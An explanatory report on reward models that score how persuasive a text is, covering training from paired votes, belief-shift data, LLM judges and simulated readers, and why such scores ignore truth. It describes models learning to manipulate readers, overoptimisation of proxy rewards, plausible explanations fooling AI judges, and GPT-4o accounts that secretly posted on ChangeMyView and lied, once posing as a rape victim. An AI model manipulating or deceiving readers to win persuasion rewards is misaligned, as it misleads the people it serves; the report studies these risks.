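# Reward models that score how persuasive an explanation is, and the risk that they reward manipulation

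## Reward models, explanations and the reasons for scoring persuasiveness

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a text as input and returns a score. Developers use the score to choose among texts written by another model, or to train that model to write higher-scoring texts. The score can represent almost any quality on which people can compare two texts, such as helpfulness or correctness. A persuasiveness score estimates how strongly a text convinces its readers, or how far it moves their belief toward a claim. A model trained to get high persuasiveness scores may learn to manipulate its readers, since misleading them can receive the same reward as informing them.

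Suppose someone asks a language model whether air moves faster over the top of an aeroplane wing or underneath it. The model correctly answers that it moves faster over the top, then writes two explanations. The careful one says that the wing turns the air downward, the pressure above the wing drops, and air speeds up as it flows into the region of low pressure, by an amount that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The confident one says that the top surface is curved and therefore longer, so the air above must move faster to meet the air below at the back edge. This second explanation is common but wrong. The two streams don't have to meet again, and on a working wing the upper stream reaches the back edge first. But the explanation is short and unqualified, and it leaves a reader feeling that the matter is settled. A language model is then given both explanations and asked only to pick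 the more convincing one. It may well pick the wrong one, and that would not be a malfunction, because it was not asked to consider truth.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses a scorer much like this. A model rates each message in a pair from 1 to 10 on each of six persuasion strategies, and the message with the higher average counts as the more persuasive.

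Asking about correctness instead does not fully remove the problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models a picture, a question and a candidate answer, and asked each model whether the answer was right. They held the answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with it. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when an ordinary justification was attached. Models also accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them.

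### What counts as an explanation

For these reward models, an explanation is a text that gives a reader reasons to accept an answer or a claim. It may be a justification written after the answer, a chain of reasoning that the model produces on the way to its answer and shows to the reader, or an argument for a claim that does not answer a question, such as a stance on public policy. Reasoning that no reader sees does not count, since it cannot convince anyone.

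Some evidence suggests that explanations and deliberate persuasion affect readers in much the same way. Cai and colleagues tested ordinary justifications, chains of reasoning, and arguments built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats. The rate at which readers rejected wrong answers fell by 12.7, 13.8 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. The readers were all models, and people might be more sensitive to the difference between a reason and a threat.

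Advertising copy is a borderline case of explanation, since a line like "Spend your weekend with a new book!" offers hardly any grounds for anything. This report includes it because the methods are the same and because advertising provides a large, well-documented example of a reward model trained on what persuades people.

Whether an explanation convinces people is separate from whether it is accurate and whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

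### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to give a text an absolute score and easier to say which of two texts is better, so reward models are usually trained on pairs of texts, with a label marking the preferred text in each pair. In the standard construction, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's final internal state into one number, $r(x, y)$, for a question $x$ and a response $y$.

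The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. It gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. If each strength is written as $p = e^{r}$, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

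Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen text already leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

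The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on how well it orders new pairs, how well calibrated it is and what happens when they use it, and should not treat its scores as an absolute measure of worth.

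The formula for the loss is also the same whichever question the labellers answered. If they marked which wing explanation was true, the careful one becomes $y_c$. If they marked which one convinced them, the same code trains a persuasiveness scorer, and the other explanation may become $y_c$. Builders of such scorers have used votes, clicks and measured changes of belief as labels, and some skip the training and prompt a general model to rate persuasiveness.

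### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection, which doesn't require retraining the writing model. A model writes $n$ candidate texts, the reward model scores them all, and the reader sees only the one with the highest score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method in conversations with British adults about politics. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's belief. At every turn they drew at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Selection raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which put it level with or above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained much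 less, 0.63 points on average. One reason may be that their candidate replies are so similar that choosing the best one makes little difference.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the writer. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes a text, receives its score, and shifts its parameters so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from normal writing, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

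$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it is large when the policy often writes text that the starting model would almost never write.

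Meta has used this method on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and labelled the version with more clicks per view as preferred. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs. They also tried predicting the click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, against the reward model, with a KL penalty and a length penalty, which they added because the language model tended to write advertisements that were too long. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those whose tool had been trained only to imitate curated advertisements.

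### Proxies and overoptimisation

The advertisers wanted sales, but Jiang and colleagues write that they settled for clicks because purchases are too rare to give a usable signal. A measure that stands in for the real goal is a proxy, and every reward model is one. Overoptimisation happens when training optimises the proxy so far that results on the real goal stop improving or get worse. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy does earn higher scores on new examples, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the developers' goal.

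To study this, researchers let a large reward model play the part of the true goal, the "gold" reward, and train smaller proxies on its preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the pattern. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold reward first rises, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then falls while the proxy's score keeps climbing. In that work a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward reached at a given distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, where gold rewards follow a bell curve with spread $s$, the gain over the starting policy is at most about

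$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log (pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely. The logarithm is discouraging. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and spending beyond that risks overoptimisation.

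This law does not cover one way a persuasiveness score can fail. The comparisons in those experiments came from the gold reward itself, so adding comparisons always brought the proxy closer to the goal. More data on what convinces people will likewise improve a model's estimate of what convinces people. But if the developer wants readers to be better informed, convincing them is itself only a proxy, and no amount of such data will remove the difference between convincing readers and informing them.

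### Why anyone would score persuasiveness

Some users, most clearly advertisers and then political campaigns, face no such gap because persuasion is what they want. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns in the US midterm elections that text voters through chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations a day and in some cases try to change voters' minds. These chatbots work from campaign-approved material. The story does not mention reward models, but a campaign texting at that scale has an obvious use for a score that ranks possible replies.

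Fundraisers have a similar motive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. In the same series of experiments, AI moved opinions on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. For the debating comparison, the researchers only prompted the models with a persuasion strategy, so any gain from selecting or training against a score would add to an existing advantage.

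Developers can also train a model to persuade without intending to. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, point out that developers now train models for jobs such as running a company or negotiating, which a model needs to be persuasive to do well. For example, rewarding a negotiating agent for the price it obtains partly rewards it for what it can get the other side to believe.

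Health advice is the most defensible use of persuasiveness scores. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites work on language models that write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. When a claim is true and readers benefit from accepting it, a score that rises with belief closely matches a public health agency's goal. However, the score still does not distinguish readers persuaded by sound evidence from those persuaded by an invented statistic.

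Teachers face a milder version of the same difficulty. A pupil who makes an algebra mistake has to give up a belief, and an explanation that doesn't change that belief has failed, even if it was accurate. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains small Bradley-Terry models to score tutors' replies. A tutor's reward model should presumably give some weight to whether the pupil is persuaded, but a pupil can accept a rule without understanding it.

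Safety researchers want the score for the opposite reason, to find out how dangerous a model is. OpenAI classed GPT-4o's persuasive capability as a "medium" risk, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such risks should be compared with those of the television and digital advertisements that campaigns already run. Experiments on people are slow and expensive; the 2025 study of British adults needed 76,977 participants. An automatic score would be far cheaper. It would also be dual-use, since a model that predicts which reply will change someone's mind can be used to select that reply, as one was in the 2025 study.

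The reason most relevant to AI safety is that people cannot check some answers for themselves. Training from comparisons relies on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, which Lambert calls a core intuition of the method. This may no longer hold for a long proof or a large body of code. Developers would then want the model to explain its answer well enough for a person to judge it, and they would reward explanations that succeed. But a rater who cannot check the answer has little to go on except the explanation, so the label may record only whether the explanation was convincing, rather than whether the answer was right. Developers can therefore build a persuasiveness scorer without meaning to.

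## How a model is trained or prompted to score persuasiveness

The confident wing explanation from earlier cites the wing's longer upper surface and falsely claims that the two streams of air must meet at the back edge. A developer can score its persuasiveness in four main ways: collect votes on which of two explanations is more convincing, use records of people changing their minds, prompt a language model for a rating, or have a language model play the reader and check whether that reader's belief changes. The scores given to the wing explanations in this section are illustrative.

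### Votes on which argument is more convincing

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took short arguments from two debate websites and sorted them into 32 topics, each covering one side of one debate. They paired arguments only within a topic, so that nobody had to choose between a position they liked and one they disliked. Five paid workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs. Each worker picked the more convincing argument or declared a tie, and wrote a short reason. The work cost $5,520, or about 6.5 cents per judgement.

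The instructions told workers not to judge whether the arguments were true. In a pair about compulsory physical education, one argument claimed that 112,000 people had died from lack of exercise so far in 2011. That argument probably won the comparison, and one worker preferred it because it "uses statistics". Under the same instructions, the false step in the wing explanation would not count against it.

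To train a model to pick the more convincing of two arguments, Habernal and Gurevych dropped ties and pairs that formed loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the remaining 11,650 pairs, their best model chose correctly 78% of the time on topics it had not trained on, compared with about 93% for a good human rater. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the cleaning removed many of the pairs on which people were undecided or inconsistent.

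To also give each argument a single score, they drew an arrow from each argument to every argument it beat and ran PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Rank flows along the arrows towards the losers, so a high PageRank means an unconvincing argument. These scores were much harder for models to predict. The best rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

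A developer today would more likely fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. If four out of five raters find the confident wing explanation more convincing than the careful one, the model fits best when the confident explanation scores $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ higher. The difference would be the same even if none of the five raters believed either explanation.

Comparing everything with everything soon becomes impractical: 30 arguments make 435 pairs, and 30,000 make about 450 million. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, therefore had people judge arguments one at a time. Their dataset, IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30k, holds 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics. Ten people read each argument and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech on that side, whatever their own opinion. The score is the share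 of yes votes, weighted by how reliable each voter is:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} \rho_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} \rho_i + \sum_{i \in \text{no}} \rho_i}.$$

The reliability $\rho_i$ is voter $i$'s average agreement with other voters who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. Kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose seven voters would recommend the wing explanation and three would not. If all ten are equally reliable, the explanation scores 0.70. If the seven each have a reliability of 0.1 and the three each have 0.2, it scores 0.54.

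Average reliability was 0.12 when people judged the quality of arguments and 0.83 when the same people said which side an argument supported, so they were reading carefully but disagreed about quality. The averaged scores still predicted new head-to-head votes. At least 90% of votes favoured the higher-scoring argument when the two scores differed by more than 0.5, and 66% did when they differed by 0.25 or less. Gretz and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the score by minimising the squared error. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual scores on new topics.

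Length alone correlated at only 0.21, but Gretz and colleagues had capped arguments at 210 characters. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), whose dataset also keeps arguments to similar lengths, reports that voters' stated reasons mostly favour arguments with more information, which longer arguments tend to have. A scorer trained on votes without a length limit could therefore easily learn to reward length.

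Careful votes have also become more expensive. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports spending about 1,500 euros to have people judge 1,000 pairs for both convincingness and emotional effect. That is about 1.50 euros per pair, compared with 33 cents in 2016.

### Recorded changes of mind

People can call an argument convincing without being convinced. ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, provides labels closer to actual persuasion. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their view, they answer it with a delta symbol (Δ) and explain what changed. Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments* (2016). The labels are free because users produce them anyway, but in about 70% of the active discussions, nobody earned a delta.

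A model trained on raw deltas might mostly learn which topics people are flexible about. To limit this, Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of replies with a losing one from the same discussion, choosing the one whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's. The two lines then make similar points to the same person, and the model has to predict which line won. The dataset has 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

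Other factors also affect which replies earn a delta. The first two people to reply were three times as likely to earn one as the tenth, although in the matched pairs order alone predicted the winner only 54% of the time. Choosing the longer opening reply was right 60% of the time, and a simple statistical model that measured how the reply's words overlapped with the original post was right 65% of the time. Winning replies used calmer language and more content words that the poster had not used. The overlap result means that a scorer of this kind needs the reader's stated view as an input, because the same reply may persuade one reader but not another.

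*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes three things that a delta can mean: the poster has abandoned the view, has qualified it, or has conceded a good point while keeping it. All three produce the same label. If someone who thinks air moves faster under the wing gives the confident explanation a delta, the label is 1 whether they now accept the opposite or only grant that the top surface is longer. Shifts that seem too small to deserve a delta count as failures. People who post on a forum called Change My View have also already said they are open to changing their minds.

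Measuring opinion before and after reading captures the small shifts. If $b_0$ is the reader's belief beforehand and $b_1$ the belief afterwards, a developer can train the scorer by regression, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x, y) - (b_1 - b_0)\big)^2.$$

If a reader's belief in the claim about the wing rises from 30 to 45 out of 100, the training target is 15. This reader still thinks the claim is probably false and might not have given a delta. The model should also receive the starting belief as an input, because a reader who starts at 95 can rise by only 5, however good the explanation is.

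This kind of data is expensive to collect because each label requires a person to answer twice. Hackenburg and colleagues had 56,283 conversations for training their political reward model. Anthropic's 2024 dataset is much smaller. Each of its 3,939 records contains a claim, an argument, and a reader's agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading the argument. Persuasion for Good, from 2019, contains 1,017 conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity, and its label is a behaviour, the amount donated.

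### Asking a language model to judge

A prompted judge needs instructions but no training data, and the choice of instructions matters a great deal. A well-known rubric by Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) divides argument quality into three parts. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is the argument's power to persuade its audience, and dialectical quality is how much it helps people settle the disagreement, for instance by answering objections. In 2020, the German research group Webis published scores on all three for 1,271 arguments, derived from 42,000 pairwise human judgements.

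Suppose a judge gives the confident wing explanation 6 for logic, 9 for rhetoric and 3 for dialectic, and gives the careful one 8, 5 and 6. A developer who asks only about rhetoric will select the confident explanation, but one who averages the three scores will select the careful one, by 6.3 to 6.0. In this example, the confident explanation gets 6 for logic because the judge missed the false step.

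People, too, find it hard to judge the parts separately. Gretz and colleagues had experts rate 100 of their arguments on ten of the rubric's finer dimensions. Arguments that voters had scored highly got better ratings on all ten. The largest gaps were in relevance to settling the issue, which is a dialectical quality, and in persuasive effect.

The developer must also decide whether the judge sees one text or two. Comparing two texts suits human labellers, but *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* found that four models were severely biased towards whichever message came second. The models had to pick the message that had won a delta in each of the 807 ChangeMyView test pairs. They were right 78% to 85% of the time when the winner came second and 31% to 38% when it came first. One of them, Gemma, was right 85% and 31% of the time, so its choice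 must have changed with the order in at least 54% of the pairs.

The usual remedy for this order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. If a judge prefers the confident wing explanation with probability 0.4 when it comes first and 0.9 when it comes second, the averaged preference is 0.65. This removes the bias from the average, but it doubles the computation and doesn't help when the model can't tell which explanation is more persuasive. With the order randomised, the four models were right only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

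Rating each message separately from 1 to 10 avoids order effects. Five models that saw only the message picked the winner 54% to 57% of the time. Also showing them the original post raised this to between 59% and 62%, which fits the earlier finding that persuasion depends on the reader's stated view. Asking for a written justification had no consistent benefit.

The strategy scorer in the same work has a judge rate a message on six strategies: attacking someone's reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to action and manipulative wording. For each strategy, the judge first writes an analysis of whether and how the message uses it, then reads that analysis before giving a rating. The scorer averages the six ratings.

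The second prompt tells the model to rate how persuasive the message is, not how strongly it uses the strategy, so all six scores rate the same quality, each after a different analysis. A judge model whose analysis identifies the wing explanation as a simplification might still give it 8, because the prompt defines persuasion as the potential to change someone's opinion and includes no penalty for doing so unfairly. When two messages tie, the system has a model reword them and scores them again until one is preferred, which suggests that small changes of wording can decide close cases.

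The table gives the share of ChangeMyView pairs in which each method picked the winner. In the last column, a small neural network trained on the forum's deltas replaces the average. It takes the six ratings of both messages, along with their mean, variance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread).

| Model | Message alone | With original post | Average of six ratings | Trained network |
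|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.5% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 64.5% |

These gains are modest, given that scoring one message takes 12 model calls instead of one. The network's advantage over the plain average was statistically significant only for o3. The word-overlap model that Tan and colleagues built in 2016 reached 65% on the same test pairs, though the two studies may not have used the same portion of each exchange. All five language models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but whether a message wins a delta probably depends partly on factors outside the text.

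The network did better on the Anthropic dataset. Its typical error in predicting the change in agreement was 0.82 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.44 and 1.55 for two prompts that had a model predict the change directly. Some of that improvement may come just from learning how far people's ratings usually move, which is information a prompted judge lacks.

### Reading the belief of a simulated reader

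A judge estimates how other people would react. A developer can instead give a language model a starting opinion, show it the explanation and ask for its opinion again. In the system that Cheng and You built, the simulated reader chooses one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the writer's reward is the change:

$$r = v(a_1) - v(a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is the stance before reading, $a_1$ the stance after, and $v$ the number attached to it. If the wing explanation moves the simulated reader from 3 to 6, it earns 3. No person is involved, so a developer can compute the reward as often as training requires.

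The idea comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks a product has a 30% chance of being good, and buys only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller commits in advance to a test that every good product passes and three in seven bad ones pass. Then 60% of products pass, and half of those are good, so the buyer purchases after every pass. With an infallible test, the buyer would purchase only 30% of the time, so the seller has doubled sales without misreporting any result. The buyer's belief rises to 50% after a pass and falls to zero after a fail, so on average it is still 30%. The theory requires the average to match the initial belief for any rational receiver who knows how the sender chooses what to reveal.

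Cheng and You say they are interested in truthful persuasion, but their training set-up is less strict than their theory because the reward depends only on the reader's stance. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a Llama 3.1 8B reader on about 2,700 cases. The small model's average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it also improved against two readers it had not trained with.

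The size of the reward depends heavily on which model simulates the reader. Single messages from the same writer, DeepSeek-R1, moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points on average, Qwen2.5 7B by 0.71 and Mistral 7B by 1.48, so scores from different simulated readers can't be compared. Cheng and You had 45 people examine 149 conversations, and they found that the Llama reader generally changed its stance in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This is evidence that the simulation is plausible, but the participants were assessing the model's reactions to the messages rather than reporting their own.

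A single reward at the end of a long conversation also does little to show which of the persuader's messages helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure persuasion after every turn. They give the simulated reader a hidden personality, including a reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. After each of the reader's replies, they copy the conversation and ask the copy three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the reader's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the reader feels more open to the proposal than before. They then discard the copy so that the questions never affect the conversation.

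They don't simply take the answer. They read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and compute

$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{t,k}, \qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Here $t$ is the turn, $k$ the question and $B_t$ the belief, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose all three questions get 10% "yes" and 90% "no" before the wing explanation, and 80% "yes" and 20% "no" after it. The belief rises from −0.8 to 0.6 and the explanation gets a reward of 0.7, even if the reader would still describe its stance as "oppose". The rewards in a conversation add up to half the change in belief from start to finish, so the writer gets no extra reward just for making the conversation longer.

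In one conversation, a laboratory manager tries to get a senior scientist to register an experiment's plan in advance and repeat the result before publishing. The scientist has a hidden trait that makes him more resistant under pressure. The manager's opening question gets a reward of 0.000, and an attempt to reframe the issue gets 0.010. Proposing a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees gets 0.716, handing the decision back to the scientist gets 0.242, and the last message before he accepts gets 0.032. A reward based only on the final acceptance would have credited all five messages equally.

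The measurement takes about 0.3 seconds per turn, compared with 2.2 seconds for the reader's visible reply. A separate judge of the same size would be equally fast but would have to be loaded as an additional model.

Liu and colleagues combined these belief rewards with a judge's rating of the persuader's strategy and a larger reward for the final outcome, which ranged from +3 for acceptance to −3 for rejection. The trained model, Qwen3 4B, won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the same training without the belief rewards and 5.0% for the untrained model. Training with the belief rewards alone gave 19.2%. Doubling their weight raised the reader's belief just as much but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of cases. Asking about the reader's concerns raised the measured belief most but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what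 and when raised acceptance most and the measured belief least.

So even in a simulation, the belief score can diverge from the outcome it was meant to predict. Liu and colleagues add that the score is a simulated reader's self-report, and is only as good as that model's calibration and the questions put to it. In addition, 83% of the readings are within 0.05 of one end of the scale or the other. None of the three questions covers whether anything the persuader said is true or whether the reader feels pressured, although Liu and colleagues suggest that a question about pressure could be used to penalise manipulation. They have not yet tested the trained persuader on people.

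## What a persuasiveness score measures

Researchers use the word "persuasiveness" for three different quantities. Rated convincingness is how convincing people say a text is, as in the votes that Habernal and Gurevych collected. Belief shift is how much readers' opinions change between surveys taken before and after reading. Predicted persuasiveness is a model's estimate of either of the first two, and is what a reward model outputs.

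Suppose three people read the confident wing explanation, three others read the careful one, and a prompted judge predicts how much each explanation will change its readers' beliefs. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Belief shifts | Average shift | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Careful | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 4 |

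A developer who selects explanations by their ratings or by the judge's prediction would wrongly pick the confident one, although the careful one changed its readers' beliefs more. Familiarity could produce this pattern. Many people heard the story about the two streams at school, so they recognise it, rate it highly and have little left to learn from it.

Across all six readers, ratings and belief shifts still have a correlation of 0.83, because the readers who gave higher ratings also changed their beliefs more. But that correlation mostly compares one reader with another, and a developer needs to compare one text with another. Much of the evidence for using ratings has this weakness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their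 attitude afterwards. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a set of experiments that itself relied on ratings of Facebook-style advertisements, describes the criticism that correlations across people do not show which message works better. It also describes a finding by Ma and colleagues that the anti-vaping advertisements people rated as more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. Ratings can therefore be a usable substitute for belief shifts, but a developer has to check this across texts of the kind the model will score.

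Two results for GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between how persuasive people rate arguments and how often those arguments change minds. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments, written in the style of the forum ChangeMyView, at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich later secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView itself, and those accounts changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. The studies differed in more than their measures, since the secret accounts also lied, in one case by posing as a rape victim.

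### Truth is missing from the labels

Votes, deltas and belief shifts don't measure whether the claim was true. If the confident wing explanation shifts a reader's belief by 5 points, the dataset records 5, and it would record the same number if air really moved faster under the wing.

A common way of calculating the shift makes this omission plain. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 discuss a claim with each participant and scored the conversation as

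$$(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s,$$

where $b$ is agreement with the claim from 0 to 100, and $s$ is 1 if the model argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. The model argued for the claim when the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Moving one person from 30 to 50 and another from 70 to 50 therefore both score 20, although at most one of them can have moved toward the truth. Many of the claims have no agreed truth to move toward. One was "Social media are making people stupid", and Moore and colleagues point out that such subjective claims leave no correct belief to reward.

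*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions with right answers. Each of 320 participants read 20 short profiles and judged either whether the person earned more than a set income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter got no explanation with it, and the rest got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

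People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because people who saw explanations followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. A measure of influence would still count the neutral explanations as successful.

The explanations' wording also did not predict their influence. Text-analysis tools confirmed that the three styles differed in persuasive language, and a scorer that detects such language would have ranked the extremely persuasive explanations highest. Yet those explanations did not significantly increase how often people followed the AI, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off.

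### How well models predict changes of mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested predictions against real changes of mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each pair responding to the same post, with only one reply having earned a delta. They counted only deltas for a direct reply to the post, to rule out persuasion by a longer exchange. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, then played the original poster, reading one reply at a time and reporting whether it had changed their view.

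Agreement with the real posters was slight. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a model that answered at random would agree with the posters half the time, however often it said yes. With $p_e = 0.5$, the formula becomes $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, which means it was right about 54% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the highest, 0.178, or about 59%.

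Models with similar kappas can give yes answers at very different rates. When prompted to play the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that about 80% of the replies had changed its view, compared with only about 33% for GLM-4.7, yet their kappas were roughly 0.09 and 0.11. The prompt's wording had as large an effect. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its share of yes answers fell to about 20%. The share fell for all eight models. A developer who switched between these prompts could change the number of explanations scored as persuasive severalfold, even if the explanations stayed the same.

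The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. They tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models would leave much of the error.

Some of those mistakes come from the features the models respond to. In the table, a number above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to change the view, after accounting for the other features, and a number below 1 means they were less likely to.

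| Feature of the reply | Real posters | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Words of certainty, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | no clear effect |
| "We" and "our" | no clear effect | 0.90 |

Longer replies persuaded both people and models more often, but people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. A policy trained against one of these simulated readers might well learn to repeat the reader's own words, even though replies that did this persuaded people less often. These are correlations, however, and replies that differ in vocabulary may also differ in how good their arguments are.

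Models can get a low kappa without being poor judges of arguments, because a delta also depends on the poster's mood, knowledge and patience, which the models could not see. Some posters who gave no delta to the reply in question were persuaded later in the same exchange but still count here as unpersuaded. It is unclear how much better another person would do at the same task.

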